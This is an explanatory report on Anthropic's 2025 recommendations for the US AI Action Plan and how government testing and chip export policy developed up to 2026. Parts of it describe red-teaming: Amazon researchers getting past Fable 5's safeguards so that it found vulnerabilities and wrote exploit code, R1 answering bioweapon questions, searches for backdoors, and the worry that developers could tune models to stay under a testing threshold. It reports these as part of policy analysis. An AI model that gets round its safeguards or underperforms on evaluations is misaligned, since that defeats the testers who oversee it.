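# Anthropic's 2025 recommendations for the US AI Action Plan and what became of them

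## The request for comments, Anthropic's submission and the Action Plan

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, sent the White House ten pages of recommendations for a national AI strategy that the Trump administration was preparing. The administration published the strategy on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Anthropic had asked for government testing of AI models, tighter controls on exports of AI chips, stronger security at AI companies, more electric power, faster federal purchasing of AI, and better measurement of AI's economic effects. The Plan addresses all six subjects. Some passages match Anthropic's requests much more closely than others, and the government's later actions also varied widely by request.

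### The executive order and the request for comments

The Plan began with Executive Order 14179, which Donald Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI. Section 4 (Federal Register, 2025) gave the president's science adviser, his special advisor for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 5 told the same officials to review everything the agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of that aim. Anyone who wanted to keep a Biden-era program was therefore asking for it during that review.

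The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small advisory staff with no budget authority over other agencies, led the work. On 6 February it invited public comments through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Responses were due by 15 March and limited to 15 pages. The notice suggested about twenty topics, including export controls, energy, cybersecurity and procurement. Anthropic wrote about all four, so some of the overlap between its submission and the Plan comes from the government's own list. Respondents also had to include a sentence allowing the government to reuse their text without attribution. The drafters could therefore borrow from a comment without saying so, and a resemblance between the submission and the Plan is not enough by itself to show where an idea came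 from.

The law firm Mintz (2025) put the number of comments at 8,755 in March. When OSTP published them in April, the White House (2025) reported more than 10,000. The official page run by NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected the comments, lists 10,068 after removing duplicates and off-topic replies. About 755 came from organizations, according to an analysis by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom worried about AI companies training their models on copyrighted work. The Plan contains nothing on copyright, so the number of comments on a topic evidently did not decide what the Plan covered.

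### Anthropic's submission

Anthropic (2025) filed its ten-page submission on 6 March, nine days before the deadline. The first half covers national security and the second covers prosperity. Each half has three headings, and the submission makes 30 bulleted requests in total.

| Subject | Requests | What Anthropic asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of AI models | 4 | Keep the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute; write national security tests for powerful models; provide classified computing to run them; hire a team with both security and AI expertise |
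| Export controls | 4 | Control Nvidia's H20 chip; sign anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries that host large data centers; reduce the size of chip orders that escape review; fund enforcement |
| Security at AI companies | 8 | Share threat intelligence; watch foreign AI projects together and make them a top intelligence priority; speed up security clearances; write two sets of technical standards; reward good security through federal purchasing; study the control of highly autonomous models |
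| Energy | 5 | Speed up permits and transmission lines; work with states on their permits; consider federal funds and federal land |
| Federal procurement | 4 | Remove budget and purchasing obstacles; cut procedural barriers; use existing defense and intelligence powers in full; find the civilian programs where AI would help most |
| Economic effects | 5 | Improve two Census Bureau surveys (three requests); track computing investment against growth; study the effect on the tax base |

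The AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

Some of Anthropic's largest proposals are in the running text, so a count of the bullets misses them. These include a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, a government-wide search for every task in which employees process text, images, audio or video, and export restrictions on certain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy of them can run). Anthropic also wrote there that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence shows that AI systems pose them. In its conclusion, it urged the administration to find ways to encourage companies to disclose more about how they test and protect their models.

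Most of the 30 bullets would give the government more information or more capacity to act on it, and Anthropic described its submission in similar terms. None would put a general legal duty on AI developers. Anthropic pressed harder on testing, where it said what the administration "should" do, than on the economic items, which it offered as ideas to explore.

Several of Anthropic's requests depended on Biden administration policies and institutions, and early 2025 was a bad time to ask a Republican White House to keep them. Anthropic wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute and to tighten the Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into tiers and capped their imports of advanced AI chips. It also pointed to Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security as a framework for federal purchasing. Anthropic did adopt the new administration's vocabulary of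 American dominance, and it praised the chip restrictions of Trump's first term.

### The forecast behind the requests

The submission's urgency comes from a prediction that "powerful AI" "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic defined this as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can use every interface available to a person working at a computer, can work through complex tasks alone for hours, days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Its shorthand was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the summary on its website, Anthropic was firmer, saying it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

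If the forecast is right, a government that waits for these systems before learning to test them will learn too late. Much of the submission would probably still make sense even if the forecast is wrong, since better statistics and faster permits are worth having on almost any view of AI. The 50-gigawatt target is much harder to defend without the forecast, because Anthropic derived it from an expectation that training a single frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would take about five gigawatts by 2027.

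December 2026 falls within the window Anthropic named, and AI now meets part of the definition. Models can operate a computer and work through long tasks unsupervised, but not yet dependably for weeks at a time. The early end of the window therefore looks slightly too early for AI to meet the full definition, and 2027 looks quite possible.

### How the White House wrote the Plan

Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, did most of the drafting. He described the process in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave a few weeks after leaving the government. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, Ball arrived in mid-April 2025, about a month after the comment period closed. By his estimate, the text in late April was 75% similar to the published version. He said he had done most of the research behind it before joining the White House. He also said many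 of the comments helped him and a small number were extremely useful, particularly some specific ones on power for data centers.

Getting the agencies to agree took the next two and a half months. Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly for fear of leaks and partly because he did not want every department commenting on every subject. This led to between 20 and 40 separate negotiations at once. White House offices saw the full text about a month before publication, and the agencies saw it only at the very end. By July, each agency had cleared the recommendations addressed to it, and Ball said that no agency's leadership complained of being surprised.

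Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who held the three posts Trump had named in the January order, signed the Plan. Ball left in August 2025, and in June 2026 he announced he would join OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, to lead a new policy team, as Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reported.

### The Plan's contents and legal force

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. Each lists brief objectives, followed by bulleted "recommended policy actions". Ball said the plan had more than 90 recommendations. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has 103 bullets, one of which appears twice (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

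The first pillar, on innovation, is the longest, with 58 bullets. It covers deregulation, open models that anyone can download, scientific data, worker training and the government's own use of AI, and it contains most of the Plan's material on measuring AI's economic effects. The second, on infrastructure, has 29 bullets on permits, the electric grid, chip factories, cybersecurity and related training. The third, on international diplomacy and security, has 16 bullets and includes export controls and the testing of frontier models for national security risks, the two subjects Anthropic had put first. The Plan also includes many proposals on subjects that Anthropic did not address, such as discouraging state AI laws and keeping "ideological bias" out of the models that the government buys.

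The Plan has little legal force. The IAPP called it an advisory document with no direct authority over what agencies do, and Ball noted that it contains no "shalls", the word that marks a binding command in legal drafting. None of its recommendations has a due date. The Plan makes no law and appropriates no money, since those powers belong to Congress. Ball and his colleagues deliberately chose actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets. A request that needed new funds or a new statute therefore had a poor chance of getting in, regardless of merit, and a few of Anthropic's requests suggested action by Congress.

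Trump signed three executive orders on the same day as the Plan, and these do bind the agencies. They cover bias in the AI models the government buys, faster federal permits for data centers, and the export of American AI technology. When senators asked Kratsios about progress that September, in a hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), his first example was the export program, for which the order had set a 90-day deadline. This fits Ball's remark that provisions with deadlines are the ones that get done. Kratsios also told the senators that the executive branch was limited in what it could do without Congress.

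The Plan depends on persuasion for everything else. OSTP oversees the work, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), but it cannot order a department to act. Ball thought that agencies would act if senior people in the White House kept caring, and that a call to the chief of staff could deal with the ones that stalled. Contributors to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) doubted that the agencies could deliver. Stephanie Pell pointed to the administration's mass dismissals of federal workers, and Raj Korpan noted that it had canceled more than 1,600 National Science Foundation grants while giving the foundation sweeping new tasks. Both objections seem fair, whatever one thinks of the recommendations.

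### Two ratings for each request

Each of Anthropic's requests needs two ratings, one for whether the Plan recommended it and one for whether the government did it, because the government might not carry out a recommendation and might act without one.

The first compares the request with the text of the Plan. A request counts as adopted if the White House recommended the same action, as changed if it pursued the same aim by another or a weaker action, and as left out if the Plan contains nothing that corresponds. Adopted and changed are the hardest to tell apart, so the test is to imagine an agency that carries out the Plan's recommendation to the letter. If Anthropic would then have what it asked for, the request was adopted, even if the wording differs or another department takes the lead. Otherwise, it was changed. For example, if a company asks for a rule requiring some safety measure,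 a recommendation to issue the rule adopts the request, while a recommendation to study the measure or publish voluntary guidance on it changes the request. A request can count as adopted whether or not Anthropic thought of the idea first.

The second rating covers what the government did up to December 2026, regardless of what the Plan contains. A request is rated "carried out" if the government took the step and "not carried out" if it did not. It is rated "reversed" if the government took the step and later undid it, or if it moved policy in the opposite direction.

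## Government testing of AI models for national security risks

Anthropic put government testing of AI models first in its submission, and the White House adopted most of what it asked for. The government's later actions are harder to assess. It kept the testing center Anthropic wanted to save, and the center signed up more companies. But in June 2026, Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, the leading role in judging how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. The White House has kept the rules of that process private.

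### The four requests and the evidence for them

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model quickly, regardless of who built it. In one of its four requests, it asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's testing and research agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute had announced those agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

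The other three recommendations would have given the testers more resources. Anthropic wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, to write national security evaluations with the AI companies, the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security. NIST would also write a protocol for running them systematically. Anthropic asked for enough classified computing, in the cloud and on government premises, to do thorough tests. Some questions about weapons are secret, and testers cannot put them on an ordinary commercial server. Anthropic also asked for a federal team that combined national security knowledge with technical skill in AI.

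Anthropic offered two pieces of evidence, both about biological weapons. The first was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025, was better than earlier Claude models at helping with some parts of developing them. Anthropic found this in internal tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. The second was DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model anyone can download. Anthropic did not consider R1 dangerous in itself, but in early tests R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording was plainly malicious.

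Anthropic said R1 was not yet a serious threat and called the Claude result only "concerning". But if models keep improving as Claude did, and some developers release models that refuse as little as R1, somebody will eventually publish a capable model that helps anyone who asks. That seems a reasonable argument for building testing capacity early, though the evidence was thin. The submission gives no scores and only cites the technical report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the R1 result was one company's finding about a competitor.

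Just before presenting this evidence, Anthropic made its only statement in favor of a legal duty on AI developers, saying they "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence of them. It did not ask for that requirement in 2025. The government would first build the capacity to test, then gather evidence, then decide whether to require testing. Anthropic did not say who would judge the evidence, how much would be enough, or what should happen when a model does badly. A duty to test is much weaker than a license, since a company could run every required test, get alarming results and still be free to release the model.

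### The Plan's wording

The Plan has a section on evaluating national security risks in frontier models, and the text in AGORA closely matches Anthropic's list. The Plan refers to the AI Safety Institute by its new name, CAISI.

| Anthropic's position | The Plan's recommendation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the institute and build on its agreements with companies | CAISI leads evaluations of frontier models in partnership with their developers | Adopted |
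| NIST writes national security evaluations and a testing protocol with the security agencies | CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions build and update such evaluations | Adopted |
| Classified computing for thorough evaluations | Agencies adopt classified computing for AI work in general | Changed |
| A team with national security and AI expertise | Agencies, including NIST and CAISI, give priority to recruiting leading AI researchers | Adopted |
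| Required testing if evidence of critical risk appears (stated in the running text) | Nothing | Left out |

The ratings for computing and recruitment are close calls. The Plan's recommendation on classified computing appears in a passage on data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. An agency could follow it fully without giving model testers anything, so the request counts as changed. On recruitment, the Plan asks for leading AI researchers rather than a mixed team. But it also has CAISI work with agencies that know about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, which would bring together roughly the same expertise.

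Seventeen of the Plan's recommendations mention CAISI, counting one that appears twice, on subjects including incident response, foreign intelligence and hackathons. Anthropic had thought it necessary to ask that CAISI be preserved, so this was a big success on paper, but the Plan provided no money for the extra work.

The White House also added two kinds of testing that Anthropic had not requested. CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. It was also to look for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker), other malicious behavior and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. The search for backdoors fits Anthropic's wish to assess foreign models, but the censorship tests have little to do with weapons.

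The Plan does not require testing, either immediately or conditionally. It states that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", so the omission was probably deliberate.

### CAISI since June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already decided to keep the institute by 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the Plan came out, when he announced its new name. The headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the renamed institute, CAISI, "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick criticized the old institute, and CIO Dive quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But in the same statement he also told CAISI to evaluate what AI systems can do and to find vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems, which is most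 of what Anthropic wanted from it. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that CAISI would stay within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

CAISI also kept the company agreements. It renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. The request to preserve the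 institute and build on its agreements therefore counts as carried out.

CAISI was in much worse condition in 2026 than the list of agreements suggests. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and other staff have left. On this evidence, the government has not built the strong expert team Anthropic requested, even though the Plan adopted that request.

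CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Two small outlets reported that in June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop on national security grounds (Value the Markets, *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*; Mahasenan, 2026, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*). Mahasenan added that the tests continue and the results go to other parts of the government. The Associated Press did not name Cairncross but reported that the publications suddenly stopped and that Congress began asking why in August.

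The Associated Press reported in the same story that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an office that can increase CAISI's budget can also pressure it. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement and pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and in autumn 2026 CAISI's official name became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

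### Executive Order 14409

While CAISI was losing directors, the White House was working out a separate testing process in response to a jump in the hacking ability of AI models, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the administration appeared to be rethinking its hard line against safety measures. One idea under discussion would have required the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) later summarized the concern that these models can find previously unknown software flaws, write working attacks on them and run complex operations with little human help.

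Trump was due to sign an order in May but called it off. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), he worried it would weaken American companies' lead over China. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some industry officials wanted 14, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) noted, and the final order has 30. Trump signed it on 2 June. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and its testing process works like this:

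1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up the process, consulting NIST and several White House officials.
2. They write a classified set of benchmarks for advanced hacking ability, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
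4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, so the public may get it later still. Section 3(c) rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the process voluntary in form but pointed out how much institutional structure the order creates.

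The order covers much of Anthropic's request for evaluations and a testing protocol, so the request counts as carried out. But Anthropic wanted NIST to lead and consult the security agencies, whereas under the order the security agencies and the Treasury lead and consult NIST. The benchmarks also measure only hacking. Anthropic's evidence in 2025 was all about biological weapons, for which the government still depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements.

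The request for classified computing is harder to rate. It also appears to have been carried out, at least at the NSA, which can hardly run classified benchmarks without classified computers. It is much less clear whether CAISI has what it needs.

Anthropic had said that testing should become mandatory if there was evidence of critical risk, but the order does not require it. Such evidence arguably existed by then. House Republicans, members of the president's own party, had described models that can hack with little human help, which is close to the evidence Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic nonetheless welcomed the order as "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". According to The Decoder's *Trump’s new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI went further than both the order and Anthropic. In a strategy paper, it called for mandatory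 testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

### The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

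Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and described it the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States. Export law treats giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

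The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, using prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government recalled a product over something attackers could already do with other products. But Anthropic was defending its own model, and the government's letter made no technical case to compare with Anthropic's.

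Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic said, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls in the 12 June letter, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted him as saying that exports of the models no longer needed a license. Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

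The restriction lifted on 30 June was an export control, formally unrelated to Executive Order 14409. Section 3(c) limits only the order's own testing process and leaves the Commerce Department's export powers alone, so there is no legal contradiction. But companies deciding whether to join the voluntary process had just seen how forcefully the government could act outside it. Anthropic's submission had asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, though the company surely did not intend a ban on its own paying customers.

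The dispute also exposed a weakness in relying on tests alone. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, but nobody had agreed on which findings would be bad enough to justify pulling the model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

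Anthropic also came to favor stricter regulation. In 2025 it had supported mandatory testing only if the evidence justified it. On 12 June 2026 it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and complained that the Commerce Department's action met none of these standards. On 30 June it called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and a large allocation of computing power for government tests. This last offer is a small sign that government testers still lacked enough computing power.

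### A testing framework nobody outside can read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. A White House official said the framework was complete by then but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through it with industry representatives, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that saw it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

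The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn which companies were covered, what criteria the evaluators used or who the trusted partners were. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued over the undisclosed framework by early September, and also covers criticism from the nonprofit Protect Democracy. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right then wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they argued on grounds of competition as much as safety, because the largest developers know the rules while the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

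The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September, and the White House does not seem to have released the framework since. Mingyan Liu still described the criteria for trusted partners as missing in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October proposal from the Federation of American Scientists.

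There is a decent case for a voluntary, classified process. If the benchmark were published, developers could train their models to do well on it, or to stay just under the threshold. Attackers could learn from published results which model to use and for what. A voluntary process needs no act of Congress, so the administration could have one running within months of the scare over hacking. Trump's worry about slowing American companies is easier to answer when no company has to wait for permission. The largest developers were already letting CAISI test their models, though no law required it.

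These are good reasons to classify the test questions, the threshold and perhaps the scores, but not to hide the rest. The government could tell small developers how to apply, how long each step takes and how it picks trusted partners without revealing anything that would help someone attack a power station.

Liu's main criticism is that the NSA director helps write the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through without the 30 days of access, and one set too low would pull in models that pose no special risk. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments while the government keeps the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra check would take time and money, but the centers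 already have secure facilities, staff and contracts with the Defense Department.

Those contracts limit how much the proposal would fix. The centers have little reason to be lenient with AI companies, because they do not depend on them for funding. But they do depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may hesitate to tell the NSA that it misjudged a model.

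## Control of the H20 and other AI chips sold to China

Export controls were the second subject in Anthropic's submission, and its first request on them was to control the H20. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 US export limits so that it could sell the chip in China. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 in April 2025, about five weeks after Anthropic's request, but reversed that decision in July, just before the White House published the Plan. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. Chinese companies have received few chips under either the July or the December decision, largely because Beijing discouraged or restricted the purchases.

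### The H20's fast memory

The 2023 limits covered a chip's computing power but not its memory speed, so Nvidia cut the H20's computing power and gave it fast memory. The H100 was then the standard chip for training leading models, and Anthropic accepted that the H20 was worse than the H100 at initial training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. But the H20 is very good at producing text with a trained model, and Anthropic asked the administration to close what it called a loophole.

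A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does a small calculation with each one. The most tokens per second a chip can produce for a single user is therefore its memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can read from memory per second) divided by the size of the model.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights stored at one byte each. That makes 70 gigabytes, which fits on any of the three chips below. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations. The chips' widely published specifications then give these results:

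| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Time to read the weights once (milliseconds) | 17.5 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Maximum tokens per second for one user | 57 | 48 | 69 |
| Computing power (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| Time to do the calculations for one token (milliseconds) | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the H20, reading the weights from memory takes about 18 times as long as calculating with them, so more computing power would barely help. The H20 is about 19% faster than the H100 at this task, despite having 15% of its computing power.

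Companies usually process many users' requests together, though, so the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them. The more requests it combines, the more computing power matters, and at some point the H100 overtakes the H20. Memory speed still matters, because the chip must also keep rereading stored data about each user's conversation. In initial training, the chip processes thousands of tokens for every reading of the weights, and the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. Anthropic's description of the H20 was fair, although the H20's advantage is clearest when it writes long answers for a few users at a time.

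By 2025 developers also relied on text generation to train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. A chip that is poor at initial training can still help a developer build a better model by generating these attempts. Reasoning models also write out long chains of working before they answer, which makes them more expensive to run. A limit based only on computing power made more sense when most of the effort went into initial training.

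### The April restriction and the July reversal

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export H20s to China. The government granted none at first, so the requirement worked as a ban, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China under license. The government now stood to earn money from sales it had stopped in April on security grounds, but the payment did nothing to reduce the security risk.

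The Plan came out about a week after the reversal, and it could hardly recommend a control that the administration had just dropped. It calls denying adversaries access to advanced computing power "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Its recommendations on that subject cover enforcement of existing controls and parts for chipmaking machines. None names the H20 or would restrict any chip that companies could already sell legally, so Anthropic's request counts as left out, although the Plan shares its aim.

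Anthropic quoted the Plan's sentence with approval on the day the Plan came out, and urged the administration to keep export controls on the H20. It acknowledged that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, already had chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But Huawei struggled to make enough of them, and no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. Anthropic therefore expected H20s to make up for much of China's shortage of AI chips. It also predicted that buying American chips would not stop the Chinese Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance.

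That prediction held up within weeks. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20 and then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The feared surge of H20s into China did not happen, though Anthropic could not have known in July that Beijing would discourage purchases. The US government imposed the control and then withdrew it, so the request counts as reversed.

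### The H200

The H200 was a much larger concession. It has as much computing power as the H100 and faster memory than the H20, so it is good for initial training as well as producing text. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reported that the government would receive a 25% cut for allowing the sales. The government collects the money as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 then replaced the presumption of denial for licenses with case-by-case review for applicants who met extra security requirements.

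AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports licensing figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China. The Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent. If all were H200s, they would have the computing power of nearly six million H20s.

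Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have Chinese military backing, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. That percentage is correct for approved chips, but the committee's figures do not show how many chips any company received.

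Very few chips seem to have arrived. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the US had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200 but that none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

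China's government was again a large part of the reason. In January, Reuters' sources said that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But Nvidia later told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips its American licenses covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

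### Anthropic's campaign against the sales

In March 2025 Anthropic asked for export controls on one chip and supported existing limits on chipmaking tools. In October 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained about filling Chinese data centers with American chips that China could not make itself. After Trump approved H200 sales to China, Amodei told an interviewer at Davos that selling such chips was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). By July 2026 he was writing that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China".

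The comparison was a poor one, since companies can use an H200 for many harmless things, but the reasoning behind it is more careful. In the July 2026 statement, Anthropic argued that a model's capability depends heavily on the computing power that goes into it, and that China's own chip factories can produce only a limited amount, so China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would use such models for permanent military superiority or extreme repression of its own people. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

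A policy paper that Anthropic published in May 2026 cited an analysis that expected Huawei's total computing capacity to reach only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Huawei's share could fall even while its capacity grew. If its capacity doubled while Nvidia's quadrupled, for example, its share would halve. The forecast supports Anthropic's claim that China cannot match American chip production soon, but it does not show how fast China is moving toward supplying its own chips.

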